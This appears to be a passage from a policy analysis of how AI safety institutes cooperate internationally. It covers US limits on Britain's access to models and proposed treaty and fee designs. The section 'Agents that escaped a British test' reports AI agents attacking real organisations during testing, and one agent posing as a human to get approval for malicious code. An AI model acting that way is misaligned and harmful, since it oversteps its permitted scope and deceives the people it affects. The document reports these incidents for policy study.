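A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited two unnamed sources, one of them a senior American official. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to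 withhold models from UK agency*.

The senior official gave two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies, for which "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American agencies had finished reviewing that model first.

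Britain replied publicly that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. According to The Indian Express, British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The request is fairly well sourced, though no document is public. The claim that the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is an inference from the timing and from Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government.

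### The reversal in October

On 11 October, Britain's Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) adds that spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He avoided admitting any loss of access, saying the government had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" it.

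The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, so it doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. AISI's later test of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI had. Narayan didn't name every model under evaluation, so it's unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It reflects when the public learned of the dispute more than how long the dispute lasted. AISI probably lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, from the model's launch to the reported reversal. AISI may never have lost access to an OpenAI model.

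When a journalist asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that anyone who relies on somebody else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The US centre under White House supervision

British testers were waiting for an American review under the administration's voluntary testing framework. The administration had finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, CBS News reported. The US centre, which has a role in the framework, was having a difficult year.

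In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since also served as acting director. In May the Commerce Department removed the description of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In the autumn the centre received its current name, which includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

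The centre's budget is still $10 million a year. In July, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's and its staff at more than three times, though ABC News reports that AISI has eight times the funding.

Supervision of the centre also moved. According to CNA, the news site The Information reported on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would go to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. ABC News reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed current or former officials.

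Critics worry that the centre could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants non-partisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Supporters of the move say being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

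The June export controls are some evidence for the supporters' view. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the government blocked it, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision. More access to decision-makers might give its results more influence. The critics' fear is harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed the findings of a centre that publishes nothing.

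Both sides could be right, because the centre could gain influence in Washington while losing credibility abroad. As in the model of bank supervisors, the further apart two countries' interests are, the less a host state learns from reports it can't verify. If White House supervision gives the centre more reason to protect American companies' sales, foreign governments should expect to learn less from its private assurances.

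The same change also affects access. According to Politico, Cairncross's office asked the companies to hold models back from AISI. If the centre's scientists thought British tests before release were worthwhile, they would now have to persuade Cairncross.

### Agents that escaped a British test

A home state also has legitimate reasons to be careful about who tests its companies' models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) turns off some of the models' safety filters and gives them access to the open internet. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, traced them to a hacking challenge it had run 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

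The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express reported that, in the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get a person's approval for running its malicious code on a live website. Narayan said that the actions failed. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already acted by then. In a statement on this and similar incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

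Testing can therefore cause harm across borders as well as prevent it. Britain chooses how carefully to contain its tests, but an escaped agent could attack people in any country. An institute that counted only harm at home would spend too little on containment, for the same reason it would test too little.

The incident doesn't show that AISI is less careful than the developers. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. AISI's much higher rate of one run in 12 isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a single challenge with deliberate internet access and includes failed attempts, while Anthropic's three cases were successful break-ins.

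The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI by late August, about a month after the incident. According to its updates, AISI published an account of its new security measures and the remaining work on 1 October, and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked the way it did on 23 October. Publishing these probably made AISI look worse than an institute that kept quiet about similar failures, but it also gave other countries a chance to avoid the same failures.

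### Security, delay or bargaining

American security is the stated reason for the September request, and part of it makes sense. A model that is good at finding weaknesses can help defenders repair them, so American organisations that get it first have a head start. This would explain why some of them had Mythos 5.1 when nobody abroad did. It doesn't explain why AISI had to wait, because a head start only requires keeping the model from attackers. AISI would be a danger only if it leaked the model or let it escape during a test. That was a reasonable worry after the July incident, but the senior official's reported comments don't mention the incident, and OpenAI had since trusted AISI with GPT-6 Astra.

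Even if security were the only reason, putting American organisations first gives little weight to harm in other countries. British hospitals' computers would stay vulnerable while American organisations fixed their own.

Administrative delay is a less suspicious possible explanation, but the dates don't fit it well. Officials may have been making AISI wait for the government review of up to 30 days under the June executive order, with a small and leaderless centre to help with the reviews. Even if the 30 days had begun only when Mythos 5.1 was launched, they would have ended on 1 October, ten days before the reported reversal. A wait for review would also have ended without lobbying once the review was finished, but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying.

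The White House may instead have wanted bargaining power. The Politico report came the week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York proposing a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Trump dismissed any worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". But AISI had already gone three weeks without Mythos 5.1, and none of the reports describes an American demand. Burnham also did not visibly retreat, since AI was still to be the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency.

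The lack of new regulation in Narayan's speech on 12 October might have been a concession Britain made in exchange for access. The speech included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", said Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But British governments had relied on voluntary agreements with developers since 2023, so the speech may simply have continued existing policy.

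The following evidence would help to decide between these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | American reviewers repaired specific weaknesses before AISI received a model, or made access depend on better containment | American testers with weaker containment than AISI's kept their access throughout |
| Administrative delay | Canada and Japan waited as long as Britain, and access followed soon after each review ended | Reviews ended but AISI still had to wait |
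| Bargaining | Official messages linked access to British policy on regulation, trade or the G20 | Access returned without any British concession, public or private |

For now, it seems most likely that officials made the request because they applied a security policy to a close ally without much thought, and that political pressure ended it. The administration's view of AI risk may also have been changing. Two days before the reported reversal, Trump's new AI task force told developers they must report security incidents. The evidence for bargaining is weak, but secret bargaining would leave little evidence.

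British officials may behave the same way whatever the White House's motive was. They now know that it can interrupt AISI's work with a request to two companies, so they have a reason to avoid annoying it, even if nobody in Washington has made a threat.

### A duty to test without a model

The two-country model assumed that each institute could run any tests it chose. Here we assume instead that the home state can block the host's institute from testing. The numbers are again invented, with g = 0 and the home institute at w = 0 throughout. Without access, the host's institute makes no effort, so each country benefits only from the home state's tests.

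| Host institute | Home state's gain | Host state's gain |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0, with access | 4 | 4 |
| w = 1, with access | 5 | 3.5 |
| Any weight, without access | 2 | 2 |

Blocking an institute's access to models makes both countries worse off than the non-cooperative outcome. The weight that the host's mandate gives to people in other countries then has no effect, because the institute has no model to test.

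The table also shows that blocking an institute hurts the country that does it. The home state loses 2 by blocking an institute that ignores foreigners and 3 by blocking one that counts them equally, while the host's loss falls from 2 to 1.5. The threat to block is therefore weaker against an institute that counts foreigners equally, because the home state would give up more free testing.

AISI seems to provide such a benefit. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the US centre. The centre may have found some that the companies didn't list. The United States would lose less than the model implies if its own agencies or private evaluators replaced the missing tests. It would also lose less from a delay than from a permanent block.

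AISI has other ways to learn about AI risks, but they are slower or less complete. It doesn't need the US government's permission to test models that anyone can download. In July it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it tested only downloadable models, it would learn about new abilities months after the developers of closed models did. It can also buy access to a released model like any other customer, but usually only with the safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale.

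The EU AI Office's legal powers might not have helped either, because they apply to models that developers offer in the Union, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A home state that restricts a model to domestic users can thus keep it from the one foreign body that could demand access.

A model withheld from foreign testers can still cause harm abroad. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Australian officials disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and accessed files without authorisation. Mint describes the affected website as one of the systems that AI models reportedly targeted during testing. A foreign institute that receives a model shortly before its public release would be too late to prevent this kind of harm. Two researchers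 at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other, since a duty in Britain's mandate can't oblige the United States to let a model leave the country.

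## Proposed designs and how each changes the incentives

A treaty could guarantee foreign testers access to models, which the present arrangements fail to do. Other proposals would reorganise the Network, punish countries that neglect safety, or charge AI companies a fee. The proposals can be compared by who sets the duty, whether other countries can see if a state meets it, what a state loses by leaving, who guarantees access to models, and who pays.

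### Tiers and specialisation in the Network

Before the Network first met in November 2024, its ten members had no formal way to admit newcomers or make decisions. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership.

| Tier | Who belongs | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Take part in everything and help to run the Network |
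| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun work on AI safety | Working groups and some resources, but no vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other governments, international bodies, universities and companies | Particular projects and some resources | Give expert advice |

Tiered membership gives countries a reason to stay in the core, because core members receive benefits that others don't. In the ten-country example, withholding some of the benefits from outsiders was enough to keep the group together. But the Network publishes its guidance, so a country that left the core would mainly lose its vote, which is worth little because the Network can't order anyone to act.

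Access to unreleased models would be a much more valuable benefit of membership. Adan and colleagues advise against arranging it through the Network for now. The information is too sensitive to share with members that have weaker security, and the companies and the British and American institutes probably prefer their own arrangements. The Network also cannot put pressure on companies.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a Microsoft-funded paper from a Washington research organisation, recommends giving members influence in proportion to the money, time and expertise they contribute. This could increase testing even though one member's gain in influence is another's loss. In the two-country example with g = 0, suppose each unit of effort gives a country influence worth 0.5 and takes the same amount from its partner. Each institute then raises its effort from 2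 to 2.5. The changes in influence cancel out, and each country's gain rises from 4 to 4.375, which is 75% of the possible improvement.

Tying influence to contributions would motivate governments only if they care about influence over the Network. CSIS expected the United States and Britain to earn leadership of it. But because the American centre has a small budget, the rule would now give Britain most of the influence, which might make the United States less interested in taking part. Countries that contribute little and rely most on other countries' tests would have the least say.

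CSIS also suggests dividing the work by comparative advantage once the institutes are more mature. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also sees a benefit in this but warns that institutes could come to rely on partners that later stop cooperating for political reasons. It was published two years before the White House asked companies to keep models from AISI. Assigning two institutes to each critical subject would cost more than assigning one, but far less than assigning ten.

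Institutes that specialise need a coordinator, and *Safer together* compares three options: a secretariat that rotates among members, one that stays in a single country and one inside an international organisation such as the OECD. A rotating secretariat shares influence among members but loses experience at each handover. A permanent host may favour its own priorities. An international organisation would be slower, but it could collect contributions in proportion to each country's GDP. This common fund could pay for safety tests in Swahili that Kenya can't afford, even if other members' mandates give little weight to Kenyans.

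### Rules on what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a rule for deciding what the two institutes should tell the rest of the Network. If sharing some information would be useful, an official asks two further questions:

1. Does it include sensitive company secrets?
2. If it leaked, could it help somebody to build more capable AI or endanger national security?

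If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it keeps the information from the Network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, it decides case by case.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early research | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Forecasts of AI abilities and risks | Access to unreleased models |
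| Test software | Detailed test methods | Model weights and other company secrets |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after release | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr's rule starts from what Britain and the United States would gain by sharing, so it excludes the information a host state needs most, a warning before release. The exclusion is partly selfish, but it also reflects the risk that developers would stop handing over their models if an institute passed their secrets to nine others.

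An institute would avoid some of this conflict by splitting a finding into parts. It could, for example, tell hospitals abroad which systems to protect without describing the attack. Thurnherr accepts that less detailed incident reports might be suitable to share and recommends finer categories. Rough warnings can still be valuable, as in the example of an institute that reports only two levels of risk.

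Each institute could keep a dated record of its serious findings and open it to partners some months after the model's release, when the information is less sensitive. Partners could then see whether the institute had withheld a warning. They would learn too late to prevent that harm, but an institute that expected them to check would have a reason to warn them in time.

### Accepting another institute's tests

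Mutual recognition would go further than sharing results. It could work as follows:

1. The institutes agree what a test should measure and how to run and score it.
2. One of them tests a model and sends its partners the score, the settings and the logs.
3. The partners check the records and perhaps rerun a small part of the test.
4. They accept the result and use their own staff for something else.

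*Safer together* points out that accepting another institute's test results would save institutes money and spare developers repeated tests. It could also let more faults through. If each test misses 20% of dangerous faults, two completely independent tests would both miss only 4%, so a country that accepted a single result would miss five times as many.

Accepting a foreign result instead of repeating the test loses less when the two tests have the same blind spots. If the second test catches only a quarter of what the first missed, it reduces the miss rate from 20% to 15%. Common methods make foreign results easier to accept but repeat tests less useful. A sensible compromise would be for institutes to accept each other's routine test results and repeat the tests for the worst risks with different methods.

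To stop governments from waiting for each other's results, an agreement could base the amount of testing each institute owes on its budget, and let it use foreign results only if it has done that much. A country that left would have to run the tests itself, so leaving would be expensive even without a penalty.

However, a government's refusal to recognise a foreign test harms a developer only where testing is compulsory, as it is for aircraft. In most countries an AI model needs no certificate, so the developer loses nothing. The EU could make recognition valuable to developers by accepting foreign institutes' tests as evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Elsewhere, recognition would mostly save the institutes' own time.

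### A joint role in standards

The institutes could also agree on good safety practice without relying on each other's tests. Adan and colleagues suggest starting with safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The institutes would work out what a good framework contains and how to check that a company follows it. Each government would decide for itself how much risk to accept.

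CSIS compares common definitions to a measuring stick on which each country can choose a different point. Governments therefore give up little sovereignty, and companies benefit because they can use one method instead of ten to show that a product is safe. Once companies and institutes use a standard, a country that adopts a different one makes extra work for itself, so the arrangement needs little enforcement.

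Countries may still disagree about what the standards should say. CSIS sees American participation partly as a way to influence the rules that the EU applies to American companies. That gives the United States a selfish reason to take part, which is useful, but it also gives American officials a reason to argue for weak standards.

A voluntary standard can gain legal force if the EU AI Office adopts it, because the Office can punish companies that don't comply. Otherwise, standards improve the tests that institutes already run, but they don't require more tests or give anyone access to a model.

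### Certification backed by trade bans

Trade bans would give countries a stronger reason to comply. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, three of them explain how it would work:

1. A few states found the organisation and agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
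2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and enforcement meet the standards.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to them.
5. Countries outside lose trade, which gives them a reason to improve their rules and join.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an international organisation that would certify governments and leave them to oversee companies and individual AI models. Its precedents are the aviation body ICAO, the shipping body IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The proposal does not cover military AI.

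In the ten-country example, a country that leaves a group of k members gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 from doing less testing but loses trade with the k − 1 remaining members. It therefore stays if its trade with each of them is worth at least (k − 3)/2.

| Members | Gain from leaving without a trade ban | Trade loss per partner needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 12 | 2 |
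| 10 | 31.5 | 3.5 |

The same figures apply to a country deciding whether to join. Trager and colleagues hope a small group of founders would gradually attract others. In this example, though, a ban strong enough to bring in a fifth member is too weak to bring in a tenth, because each new member makes staying outside more attractive. Lower standards would make it easier to bring every country in.

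The members must also be willing to carry out the ban, which reduces their own trade too. If one of ten countries leaves, each of the other nine gets 41.5, but only 38 if banning its goods costs each of them 3.5. Trager and colleagues partly solve this by making the bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its certificate. But somebody would still have to withdraw that certificate, even from an important trading partner.

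A ban would be especially hard to enforce on goods designed with AI. A French company might use an American model to write the software for a washing machine, and a customs officer couldn't tell. Refusing the washing machine also wouldn't protect anyone from the model, whereas grounding an aircraft protects people from the aircraft. If the United States weren't among the founders, a ban would also cut them off from most of the leading models.

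A group that included the United States would have a better chance. The American government already coordinates trade policy on AI with its allies. In November 2026, it and nine partners signed a declaration on secure supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes the declaration as including joint work against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. But those partners were protecting their own technology, and VOA mentions no condition that it be tested for other people's safety.

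The founders of a certification scheme could include duties for the institutes. The standard might require each country to have a competent institute, to let foreign testers examine its companies' models, and to warn other members of serious faults. Inspectors could check the institute's mandate and staff numbers, but they would find it much harder to detect a withheld warning.

### Duties that begin at a threshold

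*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Such a treaty could impose heavier duties only when a model reaches an agreed level of ability. Until then, countries would test their models and report the results. Once a model crossed the threshold, its home country might have to notify the others, open the model to a joint test and delay its release.

Governments could sign easily because the demanding duties might not apply for years, so signing would be weak evidence of what they would do later. A home state with a model above the threshold would have the most to lose from a delay, and it could leave the treaty at that point.

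The home state's institute could also under-report risk. In the earlier example, the host state wants protection equal to the risk r, and the home state wants 0.1 less. If a treaty sets protection at 0.25 when the risk is below 0.5 and at 0.75 when it is above, the home state prefers the lower level for any risk between 0.5 and 0.6. Its institute would then have a reason to report that the model was below the threshold. A treaty would therefore need a second institute with its own access to the model.

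Choosing the threshold is also difficult. A treaty that used the Zero Energy test as its threshold would have required action as soon as AISI published its first results. Governments could let their institutes revise the tests without renegotiating the whole treaty, but the institutes would then decide when expensive duties began.

### Shared response plans

Preparing for an emergency is less demanding than agreeing to delay a model. *Safer together* suggests that the institutes agree in advance how to share data, test a faulty system together and contact each other in a crisis. A workable plan would also define a serious incident, name an official in each country who can answer at night, and set a deadline for the first warning. Partners could test much of this in a drill.

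The United States and China have a reason to make such a plan even though they don't trust each other much. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, the victim might mistake the attack for a military operation. A prompt explanation would help both governments, so the government giving it would have less reason to mislead than an institute trying to protect domestic companies' sales.

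US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel in September 2026. According to VOA, it was still not operating in mid-November, and senior officials were contacting each other directly. Bessent said the two sides would also discuss how to share testing methods. Even if the channel works, it will cover only two countries. They could use it to prevent a war between them, but Kenya wouldn't learn from it that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili.

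### Fees and payments

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a payment scheme that could change AI companies' incentives without bans. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their actions do to others.

Kapelko starts from a model in which two companies race to release a powerful AI system. Each may release early for fear of coming second, even when the expected damage makes release a bad bet. This happens for some values of the system whenever

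(1 − π)D > IS / (1 − 2S)

Here π is the chance that the system is safe, D is the damage if it isn't, I is the investment required, and S is the share of the system's value that goes to the second-place company. For example, with an investment of $10 billion and a share of 20%, the problem arises once the expected damage exceeds $3.3 billion.

The scheme would work in five steps:

1. A matchmaker finds two companies that could both gain by sharing computers, data or discoveries that don't affect their direct competition.
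2. It arranges the deal, which saves them the cost of searching, negotiating and checking on each other.
3. The companies pay a fee equal to the extra expected damage, because sharing makes them faster and leaves less time for safety research.
4. The matchmaker spends the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.
5. A company that bypasses the matchmaker to avoid the fee loses access to future deals.

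Companies join voluntarily, so the fee has to be smaller than both the gain from sharing and the cost of arranging a deal themselves. Kapelko expects large companies to meet these conditions easily, but the formula for the fee suggests otherwise:

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

In this formula, λ is the rate at which safety research succeeds, τ is the time spent on it before release, k is the factor by which sharing multiplies the companies' value, and μ is the rate at which that value grows without sharing. Suppose that λ is 0.1 a year, τ is two years, μ is 20% a year, and sharing adds 10% to the value of two companies worth $1 trillion each. Together the companies gain $200 billion, and the fee is about 8% of D, the possible damage. If D is more than about $2.4 trillion, the fee exceeds the gain and they refuse the deal.

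Refusing would be right, because the deal would do more harm than good. But the research fund would then receive nothing, and the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI could easily cost more than $2.4 trillion, so the scheme raises money most reliably when the danger is moderate.

Kapelko notes that the design could also fail because some safety research helps companies build more capable systems. If too much of the fund's research does this, collecting more fees can't make safety catch up with capabilities. The matchmaker would have to measure this effect for every project, and Kapelko acknowledges that no settled test exists for some kinds of research.

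The scheme places no duty on governments, but they could use payments in a similar way. Testing benefits other countries, so the money would have to go to the institute that does the testing. In the two-country example with g = 0, each unit of A's effort is worth 1 to B. If each government pays the other 1 per unit of effort, each institute chooses an effort of 3 even when its mandate ignores foreigners. The table gives A's gain first.

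| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 6.5 |
| A doesn't pay | 6.5, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both governments would like to receive payments without making any, so each would have to make its payment conditional on the other's, much as in a reciprocal mandate. Payments are easier to check than a cross-border weight because they appear in a budget. Deciding what to pay for is difficult, since a fixed price per test would reward an institute for running many easy tests.

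### What governments endorsed in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The signatories want companies to accept compulsory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they want every region to have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

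Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call. But the call doesn't bind anyone, set a threshold or create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Governments would still have to negotiate the parts that could change their incentives.

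A second group made more detailed promises on 9 November. The French presidency calls the text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They say the Network can help make methods and results comparable and accessible to more countries.

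| Governments and the European Commission | Call for Control, as of 21 September | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, the European Commission | Signed | Not listed |
| France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Not listed | Signed |
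| China, South Korea, the United States | Not listed | Not listed |

The two main home states of leading models are therefore absent from both lists. Some absent governments may not object, however. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Britain preferred to develop standards through its 2027 G20 presidency, but it then signed in Paris. The Call also remained open to more signatures.

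Nine companies signed the Paris Declaration: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Several American developers therefore made promises that their own government did not. The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down models under their control. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. OpenAI could probably keep the evaluation promise even if it agreed to another White House request to keep a model from AISI.

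The shared repository is one of the firmest commitments. The signatories agreed to create a public repository and publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations there in a standard format. Anyone will be able to see whether they have done so. A clinic in Nairobi could use the results even though Kenya didn't sign. Because outsiders benefit without joining, the repository gives them no extra reason to join, but excluding them from information that is safe to publish would be wasteful.

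The commitment on warnings is vaguer. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and promise to share information, but they recognise only the value of exploring whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help. They set no deadline for a warning and no penalty for failing to give one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the view of the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks means of enforcement. This criticism is fair, though a stronger text might have attracted fewer signatures.

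### The case against stronger designs

Some governments want to keep control of their own rules. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation after the Paris meeting but said that states could oversee models differently. A common measuring scale and a duty to warn both allow for such differences. Certification leaves less room for them, because a small country would have to adopt the founders' minimum standards or lose trade. Giving later members a vote on the standards would help, but the founders would still have set the initial ones.

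Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, criticised the Call because negotiating a world treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable. They needn't wait for a treaty, but the EU AI Office can do little about faults that harm only people outside the Union, so enforcement alone would leave some cross-border harm unaddressed.

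Narrower agreements might be quicker to reach. ChannelNews reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that states should begin with limits all its members could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. States would find it easier to agree on one type of weapon than on how to regulate a whole industry, but such an agreement would leave most of the institutes' duties undecided.

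Common rules can also spread a mistake, and Thurnherr warns that strategies become harder to correct once several countries have adopted them. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on how to report results while letting institutes test in different ways. They would give up some of the savings from mutual recognition, but that trade-off seems reasonable for now.

The most serious objection to sharing details before release is that they could leak. If each institute had a 2% chance a year of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. A leaked attack method could do more harm than the warning prevented. This risk is a good reason to send most partners a warning without the method and to have foreign testers work on the developer's computers, but it only weakly supports sending no warning.

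### The designs compared

The table describes each design as its supporters propose it. Where they leave a question open, the entry lists what governments would have to add.

| Design | Who sets the duty? | Can others see whether a state meets it? | What does a state lose by leaving? | Who guarantees access to models? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers and specialisation | Network members by agreement | They can see attendance and finished work | A vote and some shared resources | Nobody | Each government, perhaps with a common fund |
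| Rules on sharing | Each institute | Only for information that it shares | Access to partners' information | Nobody | Each institute |
| Mutual recognition | Institutes or governments by agreement | Yes, if they receive full records | The savings from using foreign tests | Nobody, unless governments add a guarantee | The institute that runs the test |
| Joint standards | Network members by consensus | Yes, for published methods | Influence and easier comparison | Nobody | Each institute |
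| Certification with trade bans | The founding states | Laws and staffing, but hardly a withheld warning | Trade, and possibly chips | Nobody, unless the standards require it | Governments, and firms that lose trade |
| Threshold treaty | The treaty's members | Only if a second institute can test the model | Whatever penalty the treaty includes | The home state, if the treaty requires it | The home state bears most of the cost of delay |
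| Shared response plan | The participating governments | Drills reveal readiness, but not every withheld warning | Early warnings from partners | Nobody | Each government |
| Pigouvian matchmaker | The matchmaker, for companies that join | Yes, if it publishes its fees and spending | A company loses future deals, and states have no duty | Nobody | AI companies |
| Payments for testing | Governments by agreement | Payments are visible, but quality is harder to judge | Payments from partners | Nobody, unless governments add a guarantee | Governments that benefit from the tests |
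| Paris Declaration | The signatories | Yes for the repository, hardly for warnings | Mainly reputation | Developers, where they consider it appropriate | The text doesn't settle this |
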